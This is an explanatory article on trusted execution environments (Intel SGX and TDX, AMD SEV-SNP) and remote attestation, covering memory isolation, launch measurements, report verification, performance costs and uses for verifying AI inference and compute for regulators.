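# Trusted execution environments, remote attestation and the guarantee processor: verifying computation on hardware someone else controls

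## Trusting a computation on someone else's machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that stops the rest of a computer, including the operator's software, from reading or changing a program's code and data. Remote attestation lets a remote party check signed evidence of what software a TEE is running and on what hardware. Both are for people who must rely on a computation on a machine someone else controls.

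A hospital might rent a server in a cloud company's data centre to run a diagnostic model on its patients' scans. The hospital encrypts the scans in transit and on the server's disk, but a processor ordinarily computes on unencrypted data, so the scans are readable in the server's memory while the model runs. The cloud company owns the building, holds the administrator passwords and chose the software that starts the machine. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with that employee's access, could copy the scans or swap the model for a cheaper one, and the hospital would still receive a plausible diagnosis. Contracts and audits make this less likely, but they give the hospital no evidence about any particular diagnosis.

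The same problem arises between AI companies and their customers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools for keeping users' data readable only inside servers whose software has passed a cryptographic check. Sometimes the party that doesn't control the hardware wants to enforce rules on its use. For example, a government might export AI chips on condition that the buyer never uses them to train a model above a certain size. It then needs evidence of what the chips compute while they are in the buyer's building.

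### What a TEE promises

A cloud server usually runs software for more than one customer. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. In ordinary virtualisation, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory. It can also pause the virtual machine, copy it, interrupt it and imitate the devices attached to it, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's current design. The host is the machine's operator and the software the operator controls, especially the hypervisor and the start-up firmware (BIOS).

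With a TEE, the hospital no longer has to trust the host's software. Asad and colleagues describe three guarantees. Confidentiality means the host cannot read the protected program's data, because the processor encrypts it in memory under a key that the hypervisor never holds. Integrity means the host cannot alter the program or its data unnoticed. Attestation means a distant party can find out which program the TEE holds. The hospital wants assurance that its diagnosis came from running a given program on a given input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and related tools, calls this assurance computational integrity.

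Vendors do not promise availability. The host still schedules the virtual machine and controls the power switch, so it can deny the program processor time or turn it off.

Customers who use a TEE must still trust some parties, but fewer than they would without one. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For Intel's TDX, it includes the processor, several software modules that Intel signs and everything the customer runs inside the TEE, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an analysis by IBM researchers. Intel publishes source code for the main module, but customers must still trust that Intel compiled the signed version from it.

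A threat model defines the attackers a design should withstand and the powers they have. SEV-SNP's threat model includes attackers who fully control the hypervisor. It excludes denial of service, flaws in the customer's own program, invasive physical attacks and many side channels, which leak secrets through timing, power use or other by-products of computing. An attack of an excluded kind does not contradict AMD's claims, but it can still seriously harm a customer who thought those claims were broader.

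### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. AMD uses one called SHA-384, whose output is 384 bits long. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrecognisably different output. Because it is difficult to find two inputs with the same output, the hash can securely identify the file. A TEE's measurement is the hash of the software loaded into it.

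Digital signatures use a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the message and the key. If somebody alters the message, the check fails. The private key must stay secret because anyone with a copy can sign any message.

The person checking also needs to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate may have a certificate of its own, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key, which the checker already has from a source they trust. AMD sets secrets in each chip's fuses during manufacture. The processor uses these secrets to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, and AMD's certificates connect that key to the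 company's root key.

The hospital no longer has to take the cloud company's word. Before it sends any scans, it asks for an attestation report, checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the vendor's root and compares the measurement with the hash of the software it prepared. If they match, it releases the scans. A match only identifies the software, so the measurement will still be correct if the hospital's own program has a back door.

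### From a security chip to confidential GPUs

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which an industry consortium standardised in the early 2000s, is a small security component, originally a separate chip. It records hashes of the software a computer loads at startup and signs them on request. This provides evidence about the machine but does not protect running programs, so an administrator can still read whatever is in memory.

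Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its Skylake processors. SGX protects part of an application in an encrypted region of memory called an enclave, which even the machine's operating system cannot access. Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022) credit SGX with bringing TEEs to mass-market processors in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*. Arm's TrustZone, common in phones, also separates trusted software from the rest, but it has no built-in remote attestation.

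AMD chose to protect a larger unit, the whole virtual machine. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), announced in 2016 and sold in server processors from 2017, encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key. The first version left the processor's registers, which hold the values in immediate use, exposed whenever control passed to the hypervisor. A second version, SEV-ES, encrypted them. A hostile hypervisor could still restore old memory contents or substitute one page of memory for another, so AMD added integrity checks in SEV-SNP, which it described in 2020 and shipped in 2021. Intel added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, launched in 2023. NVIDIA extended the idea to the chips that do most AI work with confidential computing for its H100 graphics processor (GPU), announced in 2022. A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine,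 as SEV-SNP and TDX do, is called a confidential virtual machine, or confidential VM.

Trusted execution moved from enclaves to whole virtual machines for practical reasons. To use an SGX enclave, a developer normally has to split a program into protected and exposed parts, then rework every place where the protected part needs the operating system, which is outside the enclave and untrusted. Early SGX processors also reserved at most 128 megabytes for all enclaves together, while a large language model needs many gigabytes. Cloud companies already sold virtual machines, and their customers already packaged their work in them. With SEV-SNP or TDX, a customer can protect an existing operating system and its applications with few changes.

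The convenience of a confidential VM comes with a larger trusted computing base (TCB). An enclave can hold a few thousand lines of code that an auditor could read, whereas a confidential VM usually contains a whole operating system, and an attacker can exploit its flaws as on any other computer. Enclaves are still used alongside confidential VMs. TDX relies on SGX enclaves supplied by Intel to produce its remote attestations.

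### An operator with software, or an owner with tools

In a commercial cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also controls physical access to the machines. Asad and colleagues point out that under SEV-SNP's threat model, customers need not trust this company as operator of the hypervisor, but they must trust it as physical host not to attach probes to the running machine or cut open its chips. Vendors' threat models differ on physical attacks. Cheng and colleagues list probing of the memory connections among the attacks TDX addresses, but note that it does not defend against someone who physically restores old memory contents. The declared threat model for NVIDIA's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

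This is a reasonable trade-off for the hospital. Someone with a stolen administrator password can expose thousands of servers in an afternoon from another continent, whereas a physical attack requires a person at the machine with special equipment. The cloud company itself would gain little by stealing one customer's scans and would risk losing its business.

A regulator, or a government checking a treaty partner, cannot reason this way, because the machine's owner is the party under inspection. The owner keeps the hardware on its own premises for years, and can buy equipment, hire specialists and ruin several chips for practice. It may also write the workload, which gives it control of both the program inside the TEE and the host outside it. Confidentiality against the host then matters little to the regulator, who needs integrity and attestation to hold against anyone at the site. The lack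 of an availability guarantee also matters more, because the owner can switch off a machine that would produce an unfavorable report. The regulator therefore needs a rule for how to interpret a missing report.

Hardware could verify how much computation went into training a model, where a chip is located and whether a model passed a safety evaluation, according to an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The essay proposes doing this by adding a guarantee processor to AI chips, inside an enclosure that responds to tampering. How far a regulator can instead use the TEEs already on sale depends largely on what a physical attack costs, and researchers have demonstrated practical attacks.

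### Re-running the work or proving it

The simplest way to check a computation without trusting the hardware is to run it again and compare the results. This is awkward for large AI models because GPUs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and the results vary with the software and with how the server groups requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that one different word choice changes all the text after it. Engineers can remove this variation with a modest loss of speed. The larger obstacle is that the checker needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the full prompt and the random seed, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) observes that a customer of a closed model never has these. The checker also needs enough hardware to run the model, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues,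 2026) considers out of reach for a client of a large model.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the disclosure. Such a proof shows a checker that a computation followed a stated rule and reveals nothing else, so a company can publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and then prove that those weights produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November 2026. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 proves about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, and an ordinary processor checks a proof in about 17 seconds, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s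 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. But proving still takes about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested. At the lower figure, a company serving customers from 1,000 GPUs would need some 72,000 more to prove every reply. Proving a random one in a hundred replies would add only about 72 percent to its GPU use, provided the company committed to every reply before learning which ones it must prove.

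These proofs have limits besides their cost. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default. Solberg's own system, Sable, covers a whole reply at 41 to 50 times the cost of computing it, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song objects that companies don't serve this version, so an honest company might be unable to prove a genuine answer. A company could serve the whole-number version and accept some loss of accuracy. In Solberg's tests, that version's top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3 percent of positions.

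Proving training is further off. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they cover one forward evaluation of the finished model on a 512-token challenge, not the long sequence of training steps that produced it. Song states that a FlashProve-Next proof shows that a company possesses a valid record of a computation, but not which GPU did the work. This limits its use to a regulator, because a data centre could prove every reply it sent to customers and still train an undeclared model on the same chips overnight.

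## How a processor isolates a workload from the machine's operator

A program refers to data by a virtual address, and the processor uses a page table, which the operating system maintains, to find the matching physical address in the memory chips. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. Two programs can use the same virtual address without touching each other's data, because their page tables map it to different physical pages.

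A virtual machine, or guest, adds a second lookup. Its operating system keeps page tables, but these give only guest physical addresses, which number the memory inside the virtual machine. A second set of tables, the nested page tables, translates each guest physical address into a real location in the physical machine's memory. The hypervisor writes the nested tables, so it decides which real page holds each part of the guest's data.

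A cloud company needs this power to share memory among its customers, but a hostile hypervisor can abuse it to read a guest's page by adding that page to its own tables. Encrypting the page with a key the hypervisor lacks makes the contents unreadable, but Asad and colleagues list four things the hypervisor can still do. It can switch a guest address to a different physical page (remapping), or point two guest addresses at the same page, so that writing to one overwrites the other (aliasing). It can overwrite the page with random bytes, which decrypt to garbage. It can also save a copy of an encrypted page and put it back after the guest has changed the contents (replay), which could restore a dismissed doctor's access after the hospital's program had revoked it.

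SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all leave memory allocation to the host. They also record who owns each page, and the host's software cannot forge that record.

### Intel SGX

At startup, an SGX machine reserves a region of memory called the Enclave Page Cache for enclave code and data. The processor uses the Enclave Page Cache Map to record each page's type, permissions, owning enclave and assigned virtual address.

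The operating system still writes the page tables, but whenever an address translates to a page in the reserved region, the processor checks the translation against that page's entry. It refuses the access unless the running code is inside the enclave that owns the page and the page appears at its recorded address. If the operating system swaps two of an enclave's pages, the result is therefore a fault instead of a silent change.

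The processor also controls how programs enter and leave an enclave. An application enters with a special instruction, and execution starts only at a point the developer fixed when building the enclave. Without this rule, the operating system could jump past a password check into the code behind it. The application leaves with another instruction. If an interrupt arrives while the enclave is running, the processor saves the enclave's registers in the enclave's own memory and replaces their contents with harmless values before the operating system handles the interrupt. Code inside an enclave cannot call the operating system directly. To read a file, it has to leave the enclave, let the untrusted part of the application fetch the data, and check the result.

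### Intel TDX

Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. TDX moves the sensitive part of the hypervisor's job to the TDX module, a program that Intel signs. The module runs on the main processor cores in its own mode, Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), and occupies a reserved range of memory that software outside this mode cannot access. A loader, also signed by Intel, checks the module's signature before installing it.

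The hypervisor calls the module with the SEAMCALL instruction, and the guest calls it with TDCALL. Whenever the guest stops running, the module takes control and saves the guest's registers in memory encrypted under the guest's key before the hypervisor can run. Some operations, such as reading from a device, still need the hypervisor. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor would inspect the guest's registers to see what the guest needs. In TDX, as Cheng and colleagues explain, the module instead raises an exception inside the guest, and the guest's kernel (the core of its operating system) selects the few values the hypervisor must see.

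A trust domain has two sets of nested page tables. The hypervisor writes one, which covers the pages the guest has chosen to share. The other is the Secure EPT (extended page table), which covers the guest's private memory. Only the module can change the Secure EPT, and the processor keeps it encrypted under the guest's key.

The hypervisor can therefore only request changes. To give a running guest another page, it picks a free physical page and calls TDH.MEM.PAGE.AUG. The module looks the page up in the Physical Address Metadata Table, which records every page's owner, type and size, and rejects the request if the page already has an owner. Otherwise it adds the page to the Secure EPT and marks it as pending. The guest can use the page after accepting it with a call of its own, a step described in *Intel TDX Module ABI*, an overview of the module's interface.

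Acceptance prevents the hypervisor from replacing a guest's page unnoticed. If the hypervisor removed a page and supplied a blank one at the same address, the blank page would be pending, and the guest's next access to it would fail. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the hypervisor can also block a page the guest has already accepted, but the guest then stops at its next access to that page and control returns to the hypervisor. This lets the host interrupt the guest's work but not feed it false data.

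### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD lets the hypervisor keep writing the nested page tables and has the processor check the result using the Reverse Map Table (RMP). The RMP has one 16-byte entry for each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, so it takes up about 4 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte of memory. Each entry records which guest owns the page, the guest physical address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. The table is called "reverse" because it is indexed by physical page, whereas ordinary page tables map a guest's address to a physical page.

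When a guest uses a private page, the processor translates the address and then checks the access against the page's RMP entry. If the owner or the address does not match, or the guest has not accepted the page, the access fails. The processor also checks every write by the hypervisor, but not its reads, because encryption already protects the contents. To save time, the processor caches the results along with the translations.

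Because each entry holds a single guest address, two guest addresses cannot share a page. Preventing remapping also requires page validation. The hypervisor assigns a page to a guest with the RMPUPDATE instruction, which always marks the page as unvalidated. The guest then accepts the page with PVALIDATE, which the hypervisor cannot use on the guest's behalf.

Suppose a guest has validated physical page X at its address A. The hypervisor then assigns another page, Y, to the guest at A and changes the nested tables so that A leads to Y. Y's entry has the correct owner and address, but Y is unvalidated, so the guest's next access to A raises an exception. The guest's kernel has already validated A once, so it can detect that the hypervisor replaced the page, and it should shut down. A replay fails for a similar reason. To restore old contents in X, the hypervisor must first take X back from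 the guest, and X is unvalidated when the hypervisor returns it.

This protection depends partly on the guest's software. If the guest kernel responded to the exception by validating A again, X and Y would both be valid at the same address, and the hypervisor could switch between them at will. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP suggests validating all memory at startup and refusing to validate any more later, except when the machine gains new memory.

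The RMP is stored in ordinary memory, where its own entries protect it from the hypervisor. At startup, those entries cannot protect anything until something has filled them in. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, describe this as a Catch-22 and attack AMD's solution, which is to have the AMD Secure Processor fill in the entries. This processor is a small Arm core on the same chip that runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores.

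The security processor also generates each guest's encryption key and passes it to the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. It assembles the guest at launch, keeps a protected record of the guest's settings, and signs attestation reports. It takes no part in ordinary memory accesses, so its modest speed does not slow a running guest.

SEV-SNP can also divide a guest into four privilege levels, from VMPL0, the most powerful, to VMPL3. Each RMP entry lists which levels may read, write or execute the page. For example, a small trusted program at VMPL0 can hold the keys of a software TPM while the guest's operating system runs at VMPL2. An attacker who takes over the operating system still cannot read those keys. Only VMPL0 can validate pages, so the operating system has to call the trusted program to do it. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and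 colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable feature in TDX 1.5 that lets a trust domain contain up to three smaller virtual machines under a supervisor of its own.

### A hypervisor tries to take a page

Suppose the hospital's virtual machine keeps a patient's scan in physical page X, and the operator changes the hypervisor's page tables to include X. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor could then read the scan.

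On a TDX machine, the upper bits of a physical address hold a number that selects an encryption key. Only software in SEAM may use the numbers that belong to trust domains, so the processor raises an exception if the hypervisor puts the hospital's key number in an address. If the hypervisor uses one of its own numbers instead, the memory controller checks an ownership bit stored with every 64 bytes of memory. The controller sets this bit to 1 when a trust domain or the module writes there, and software outside SEAM that reads memory marked this way receives only zeros.

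According to Cheng and colleagues, the hypervisor's writes reach memory, but each one clears the ownership bit. When the hospital's virtual machine next reads the damaged memory, the processor detects the cleared bit and hands control to the module, which can permanently shut down the virtual machine. The hospital loses its computation, but the hypervisor neither reads the scan nor changes the diagnosis. If the operator instead asked the module to assign X to a second trust domain that the operator controls, the module would find in its ownership table that X belongs to the hospital's virtual machine and reject the request.

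SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor read X, but only as ciphertext. On AMD's current processors, a feature called ciphertext hiding can withhold even that. If the hypervisor tries to write to X, the processor finds that the RMP lists a different owner and blocks the write, so the hospital's virtual machine is unaffected. The hypervisor can also use RMPUPDATE to reassign X to an accomplice's virtual machine, but that machine would decrypt the page with the wrong key and get garbage, and the hospital's next access to X would fail.

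Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also checks who owns a page. It divides the machine into four "worlds" and keeps confidential VMs in one of them, the Realm world. A Granule Protection Table records which world each physical page belongs to, and only a monitor in the most privileged world can change it. The table keeps the ordinary hypervisor out of the Realm world, but it does not separate confidential VMs from one another. A second piece of trusted firmware does that by managing their page tables, much as the TDX module does.

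### What the customer still has to trust

Misono and colleagues counted the lines of source code that must work correctly in a typical confidential VM. The guest's Linux kernel has about 2.3 million lines on both AMD and Intel machines. The firmware that starts the guest adds 206,000 lines on AMD and 764,000 on Intel. The vendors' own software adds 29,000 lines for the AMD security processor's SEV firmware and 45,000 for Intel's TDX module. Intel's total excludes the module's loader and the enclave that signs its attestations, whose sizes were not public.

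The vendor supplies little more than one percent of the code, but customers have less control over that part than over the rest. A flaw in the TDX module or in AMD's firmware affects every guest that relies on it, and customers can only wait for an update. But they can choose their own kernel, and projects such as Gramine-TDX replace Linux with a much smaller system built to run one application. An SGX enclave leaves out the operating system entirely.

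Vendor firmware has had security flaws. By June 2024, the public vulnerability database listed 49 entries for AMD's SEV family and 9 for Intel's TDX, and Misono and colleagues traced just over half of them to firmware. These counts are not evidence that Intel's design is safer, because SEV is years older than TDX and the AMD figure includes SEV's two earlier generations.

None of the designs corrects bugs in the guest. A confidential VM also gives attackers new ways to reach those bugs, because a kernel written for ordinary machines trusts input from the hypervisor. For example, a kernel uses the CPUID instruction to find out how much space the processor needs for saving its registers, and in an ordinary virtual machine the hypervisor supplies the answer. If the answer is too low, the kernel reserves too little memory, and the processor overwrites whatever comes after it. On SEV-SNP, the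 security processor can check these answers in advance, and on TDX, the TDX module supplies most of them itself. The guest still has to check its other inputs, including everything that arrives from a disk or a network card.

The guest must also protect the data it sends out. Devices normally cannot read private memory, so the guest copies outgoing data into shared pages, which the hypervisor can read. The hospital therefore needs to encrypt its network traffic and disk, just as it would without a TEE. Even then, the hypervisor can see which pages the guest uses and when, and may be able to infer something about the data from this. It can also stop the guest at any time.

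All these checks depend on the guest's software using them correctly. The hospital has every reason to choose software that does, but a company under inspection may not. It could run a kernel that shares all its pages with the host or validates the same address twice, and the processor would report no fault. A regulator would therefore have to approve the guest's kernel and confirm from its measurement that the company is running it. On SEV-SNP, it might be enough to approve a small program at VMPL0 that controls page validation, and let the company run its own operating system at a less privileged level. The small program would be far easier to audit than 2.3 million lines of Linux, but Misono and colleagues found in 2024 that software support for privilege levels was still limited.

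### What the protection costs in speed

Misono and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, compared confidential VMs with ordinary ones on the same machines. They used a fourth-generation AMD EPYC processor and two fifth-generation Intel Xeons, without GPUs. Intel supplied the TDX machine and approved the results for publication, although several are unfavorable to TDX.

| Workload | Cost with SEV-SNP | Cost with TDX |
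|---|---|---|
| Starting a virtual machine with 64 GB of memory | 102% or 231% longer, depending on the Linux version | 394% longer |
| Memory benchmarks (Phoronix suite) | 7.3% slower | 4.1% slower |
| Classifying images with AlexNet, a small neural network | 5% longer | 4% longer |
| Running BERT, an early language model | 16% lower throughput | 18% lower throughput |
| Running BERT, with idle processors kept awake | 2.3% lower throughput | 4.3% lower throughput |
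| Scientific programs (NAS Parallel Benchmarks), waiting threads asleep | 41% longer | 73% longer |
| The same programs, waiting threads kept awake | 12.2% longer | 5.9% longer |
| Heavy network traffic over TCP | 21% lower throughput | 60% lower throughput |
| Small reads and writes on a disk | 2.9% fewer per second | 2.5% fewer per second |

Isolation slows steady computation slightly, mainly because the processor has to encrypt and check memory. A read from otherwise idle memory took 16 nanoseconds longer on both machines. The guest also has to accept each new page of memory before using it, which adds a one-time delay. A program that claimed 32 gigabytes for the first time took 59 percent longer under SEV-SNP and 92 percent longer under TDX. When the researchers ran it again, with the memory already accepted, the difference was under 5 percent.

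Much of the remaining overhead comes from switching between the guest and the hypervisor. A simple request to the hypervisor took about 4 microseconds under SEV-SNP, up from 1.1 in an ordinary virtual machine. Under TDX it took about 12, up from 1.8, probably because the TDX module handles every switch. This barely slows programs that rarely need the hypervisor. But BERT's threads often wait for one another, and each time a virtual processor goes idle, control passes to the hypervisor. In the largest TDX guest, BERT caused about 99,000 switches a second.

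The researchers did not establish the root cause of BERT's slowdown, but keeping idle processors awake removed most of it. The same remedy worked on the scientific programs. The program that slowed the most took 16 seconds in an ordinary virtual machine and 85 under TDX. With its waiting threads kept awake, it took 11.1 seconds in an ordinary virtual machine and 11.7 under TDX. However, a guest that keeps its idle processors awake occupies them all the time, so the cloud company cannot lend them to other customers.

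Network traffic is slower because the guest has to copy everything through shared memory. When the researchers made an ordinary virtual machine on the Intel server do the same copying, it lost 57 percent of its speed, nearly as much as the 60 percent the TDX guest lost. The TDX guest was still faster than AMD's SEV-SNP guest, moving 120 gigabits a second compared with 72. Its percentage loss looks worse because the ordinary virtual machine on the Intel server moved 302 gigabits a second without the copying. Asad and colleagues report that on newer AMD systems a guest can check a device's identity and firmware and then let it write directly to private memory, which makes the copying unnecessary.

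## How attestation reports are made and checked

The hypervisor copies a confidential VM's firmware and other starting contents into memory, and it could copy in something else. A trusted component therefore keeps a running hash of what the hypervisor loads. On AMD machines this component is the security processor. On Intel machines it is the TDX module or, for an SGX enclave, the processor itself.

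### Hashing memory as it loads

The running hash uses an operation called extend:

`new = H(old || data)`

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. At each step, the component hashes the old value together with the next piece of data, and the result replaces the old value. The final value depends on every piece and on their order. Nobody can set it directly or remove a piece from it. An attacker who loaded a wrong page would have to find further data that brings the hash back to the expected value, which is infeasible with SHA-384.

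AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines how SEV-SNP computes the launch digest. The digest starts at zero, and the hypervisor adds memory with the SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE command. For each 4-kilobyte page, the security processor fills in a record with the current digest, a hash of the page's contents, the page's type, its guest physical address and the access that each less privileged level will have. The hash of this record becomes the new digest. Loading the right code at the wrong address therefore changes the digest, as does giving the guest's operating system access to a page it should not reach. The SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH command then fixes the digest.

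The digest leaves out the contents of some pages. The secrets page, for example, holds fresh random keys that the guest uses to talk to the security processor, so hashing them would change the digest at every launch. The hypervisor can also declare a page unmeasured. In both cases the record has zeros in place of the hash of the contents, but it still includes the page's type and address. So if a hypervisor declared a modified kernel's pages unmeasured, the digest would still change.

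MRTD is TDX's launch measurement. According to Cheng and colleagues, when the hypervisor calls the TDX module to add a page, the module extends MRTD with the page's address. Further calls extend it with the contents, 256 bytes at a time, so a full page takes 16 calls. Christer and Rezabek's *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild* says that SGX's equivalent, MRENCLAVE, covers the contents, positions and security settings of an enclave's pages. SGX also records MRSIGNER, a hash of the public key of the enclave's author. A customer who checks MRENCLAVE accepts only one exact build. Checking only MRSIGNER is less work because the value stays the same across updates, but the customer then accepts anything the author has signed.

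### Software that loads later

A TDX guest's MRTD normally covers only its virtual firmware, because the operating system and applications load afterwards. To measure these, TDX gives each guest four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. They start at zero, and the guest's own software extends them. The firmware records its configuration in RTMR0. It records the kernel, the boot settings and the initial file system in RTMR1 before starting the kernel. RTMR2 is for applications, and Cheng and colleagues list RTMR3 as reserved.

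A malicious kernel could extend RTMR2 with the hash of an approved application and then run a different one. But the firmware has already recorded that kernel in RTMR1, and the kernel cannot erase the entry. RTMR2 is only as reliable as the kernel that filled it, so someone checking the registers has to start with MRTD and work upwards.

SEV-SNP has no runtime measurement registers. Asad and colleagues explain that in a common setup, the hypervisor loads the kernel and initial file system at launch, so the launch digest covers them along with the firmware, the kernel's command line and the starting register values. The digest does not cover files on disk or code the guest downloads. The guest's owner can cover the disk too by putting a hash of the whole disk in the kernel's command line and using a kernel that checks every block it reads against that hash.

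A launch measurement gives no information about later events. Ménétrey and colleagues note that AMD's first two generations of SEV could attest only during launch. A SEV-SNP guest can request a report at any time, but a report requested six months after launch contains the same launch digest as one from the first day, even if an intruder has taken over the kernel in between. TDX's runtime registers might not reveal the intrusion either, because they contain only what the guest's software recorded.

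### What a report contains and who signs it

| Information | SEV-SNP report | TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | MEASUREMENT, the launch digest | MRTD |
| Software loaded later | No field | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
| Whether the host may debug the guest | A bit in POLICY | A bit in ATTRIBUTES |
| Firmware versions | Four fields covering firmware and microcode | Version numbers for the processor and TDX module, and a hash of the module |
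| Data supplied by the workload | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes |

A SEV-SNP report is about a kilobyte long. It identifies the chip, unless the host has hidden this, and shows platform settings such as whether ciphertext hiding is on. The format is still changing. AMD's January 2025 specification describes version 3, and Asad and colleagues describe version 5, which adds a list of the security fixes active at launch and another of those active now. A checker can use these lists to tell whether a fix is active or the firmware is merely new enough to support it.

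The workload can put anything in its 64 bytes, and the signer does not interpret them. To commit to something longer, the workload supplies a hash of it.

On AMD machines, the security processor itself signs the report. The guest sends its request in messages encrypted with a key from the secrets page. The hypervisor carries these messages but cannot read them, alter them unnoticed or replay old ones. The host can also request a report about a guest, but the firmware then fills the 64 bytes with zeros, so the host cannot attach its own data.

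Intel's process has an extra stage. The guest gives its 64 bytes to the TDX module, which obtains a report from the processor. The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. Checking the code requires the same key, which never leaves the processor because anyone who had it could forge reports, so only software on the same machine can check the report. The guest passes the report to the quoting enclave, an SGX enclave supplied by Intel, which has the processor check the code and then signs the report with its own attestation key. Anyone can check the result, which is called a quote. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with a key tied to the machine, and Intel certifies the machine's key.

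SGX enclaves get their quotes in much the same way. This arrangement means that TDX customers must also trust SGX, because an attacker who extracted the quoting enclave's key could sign false quotes for confidential VMs. Intel now lists a specification for a quoting extension to the TDX module, which would presumably let the module sign quotes instead of the enclave.

### Who does the checking

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for these exchanges. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard.

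The attester produces the evidence. In the hospital's case, the attester is the rented virtual machine and the processor it runs on. The verifier checks the evidence against a policy. The relying party, here the hospital, acts on the result by deciding whether to send its scans. An endorser vouches that the attester can produce trustworthy evidence, as AMD does when it certifies a chip's key. A reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect.

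One organisation can have several roles, so the hospital could run its own verifier. But according to a draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this, because the evidence can be complex. The hospital could instead forward the evidence to an outside verifier. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an employer's background check. In their passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result that it can show to many relying parties.

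With an outside verifier, the hospital needs only one public key, but it has to trust that verifier completely. If the cloud company ran the verifier, the hospital would again have to take the company's word. A verifier's results can also go out of date. It might approve a firmware version in the morning and learn of a serious flaw that afternoon, so relying parties need to limit how long they accept a result.

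### One verification from start to finish

Suppose the hospital runs its own verifier and rents a SEV-SNP machine. The diagnostic model is on an encrypted disk, and the hospital keeps the key. When the virtual machine starts, a small program in its initial file system asks for the key. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar encrypted startup for TDX. The hospital then works through these steps:

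1. It sends the program a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The program creates a new key pair and requests a report whose 64 bytes are a hash of the nonce and its public key. The hospital checks that the hash is correct. If it skipped this, the host could answer with an old report, saved before it replaced the software.

2. It checks the signature on the report. Otherwise the host could write a file containing any measurement it liked.

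3. It follows the certificates from the chip's key to AMD's root key, compares the root with a copy it already has, and checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. Otherwise the host could sign the report with a key it had made itself, or with a stolen key that AMD had already revoked.

4. It checks that the firmware is recent enough. Otherwise the host could run an old version with a known flaw, and the signature would still be genuine. The hospital checks the REPORTED_TCB field, which gives the version tied to the signing key. The host can set this lower than the installed version but never higher.

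5. It checks that debugging is off. The launch digest does not cover this setting, so the host could load exactly the right software with debugging allowed and then have the security processor decrypt the guest's memory.

6. It compares the measurement with the expected one. Otherwise the host could run its own program, which copies every scan, on a genuine AMD processor with up-to-date firmware.

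7. It encrypts the disk key with the program's public key and sends it. If it sent the disk key unprotected, the host could read it on the way.

These steps do not rule out every way of relaying a genuine report from another machine. The nonce also shows only that the report was signed recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have collected the values in a report long before signing them. A launch digest, for example, is computed at launch, however much later the report is signed.

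By the time the hospital sees a wrong measurement, the wrong software is already running. To prevent this, AMD offers an optional identity block, in which the guest's owner signs the expected digest and settings. The security processor does not complete the launch if the guest doesn't match them. The host supplies the block and could leave it out, so the hospital still has to check the report. If the host used the block, the report includes a hash of the owner's key. A verifier can use that hash to accept any software approved with a particular key, much as with SGX's MRSIGNER.

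A regulator that approved only a small program at VMPL0, the most privileged level, should also insist on a report that names VMPL0. Each report that a guest requests names either the requester's own privilege level or a less privileged one. The small program also has to erase the VMPL0 key from the secrets page before the company's operating system starts, so that the operating system cannot request a VMPL0 report itself.

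### Where expected measurements come from

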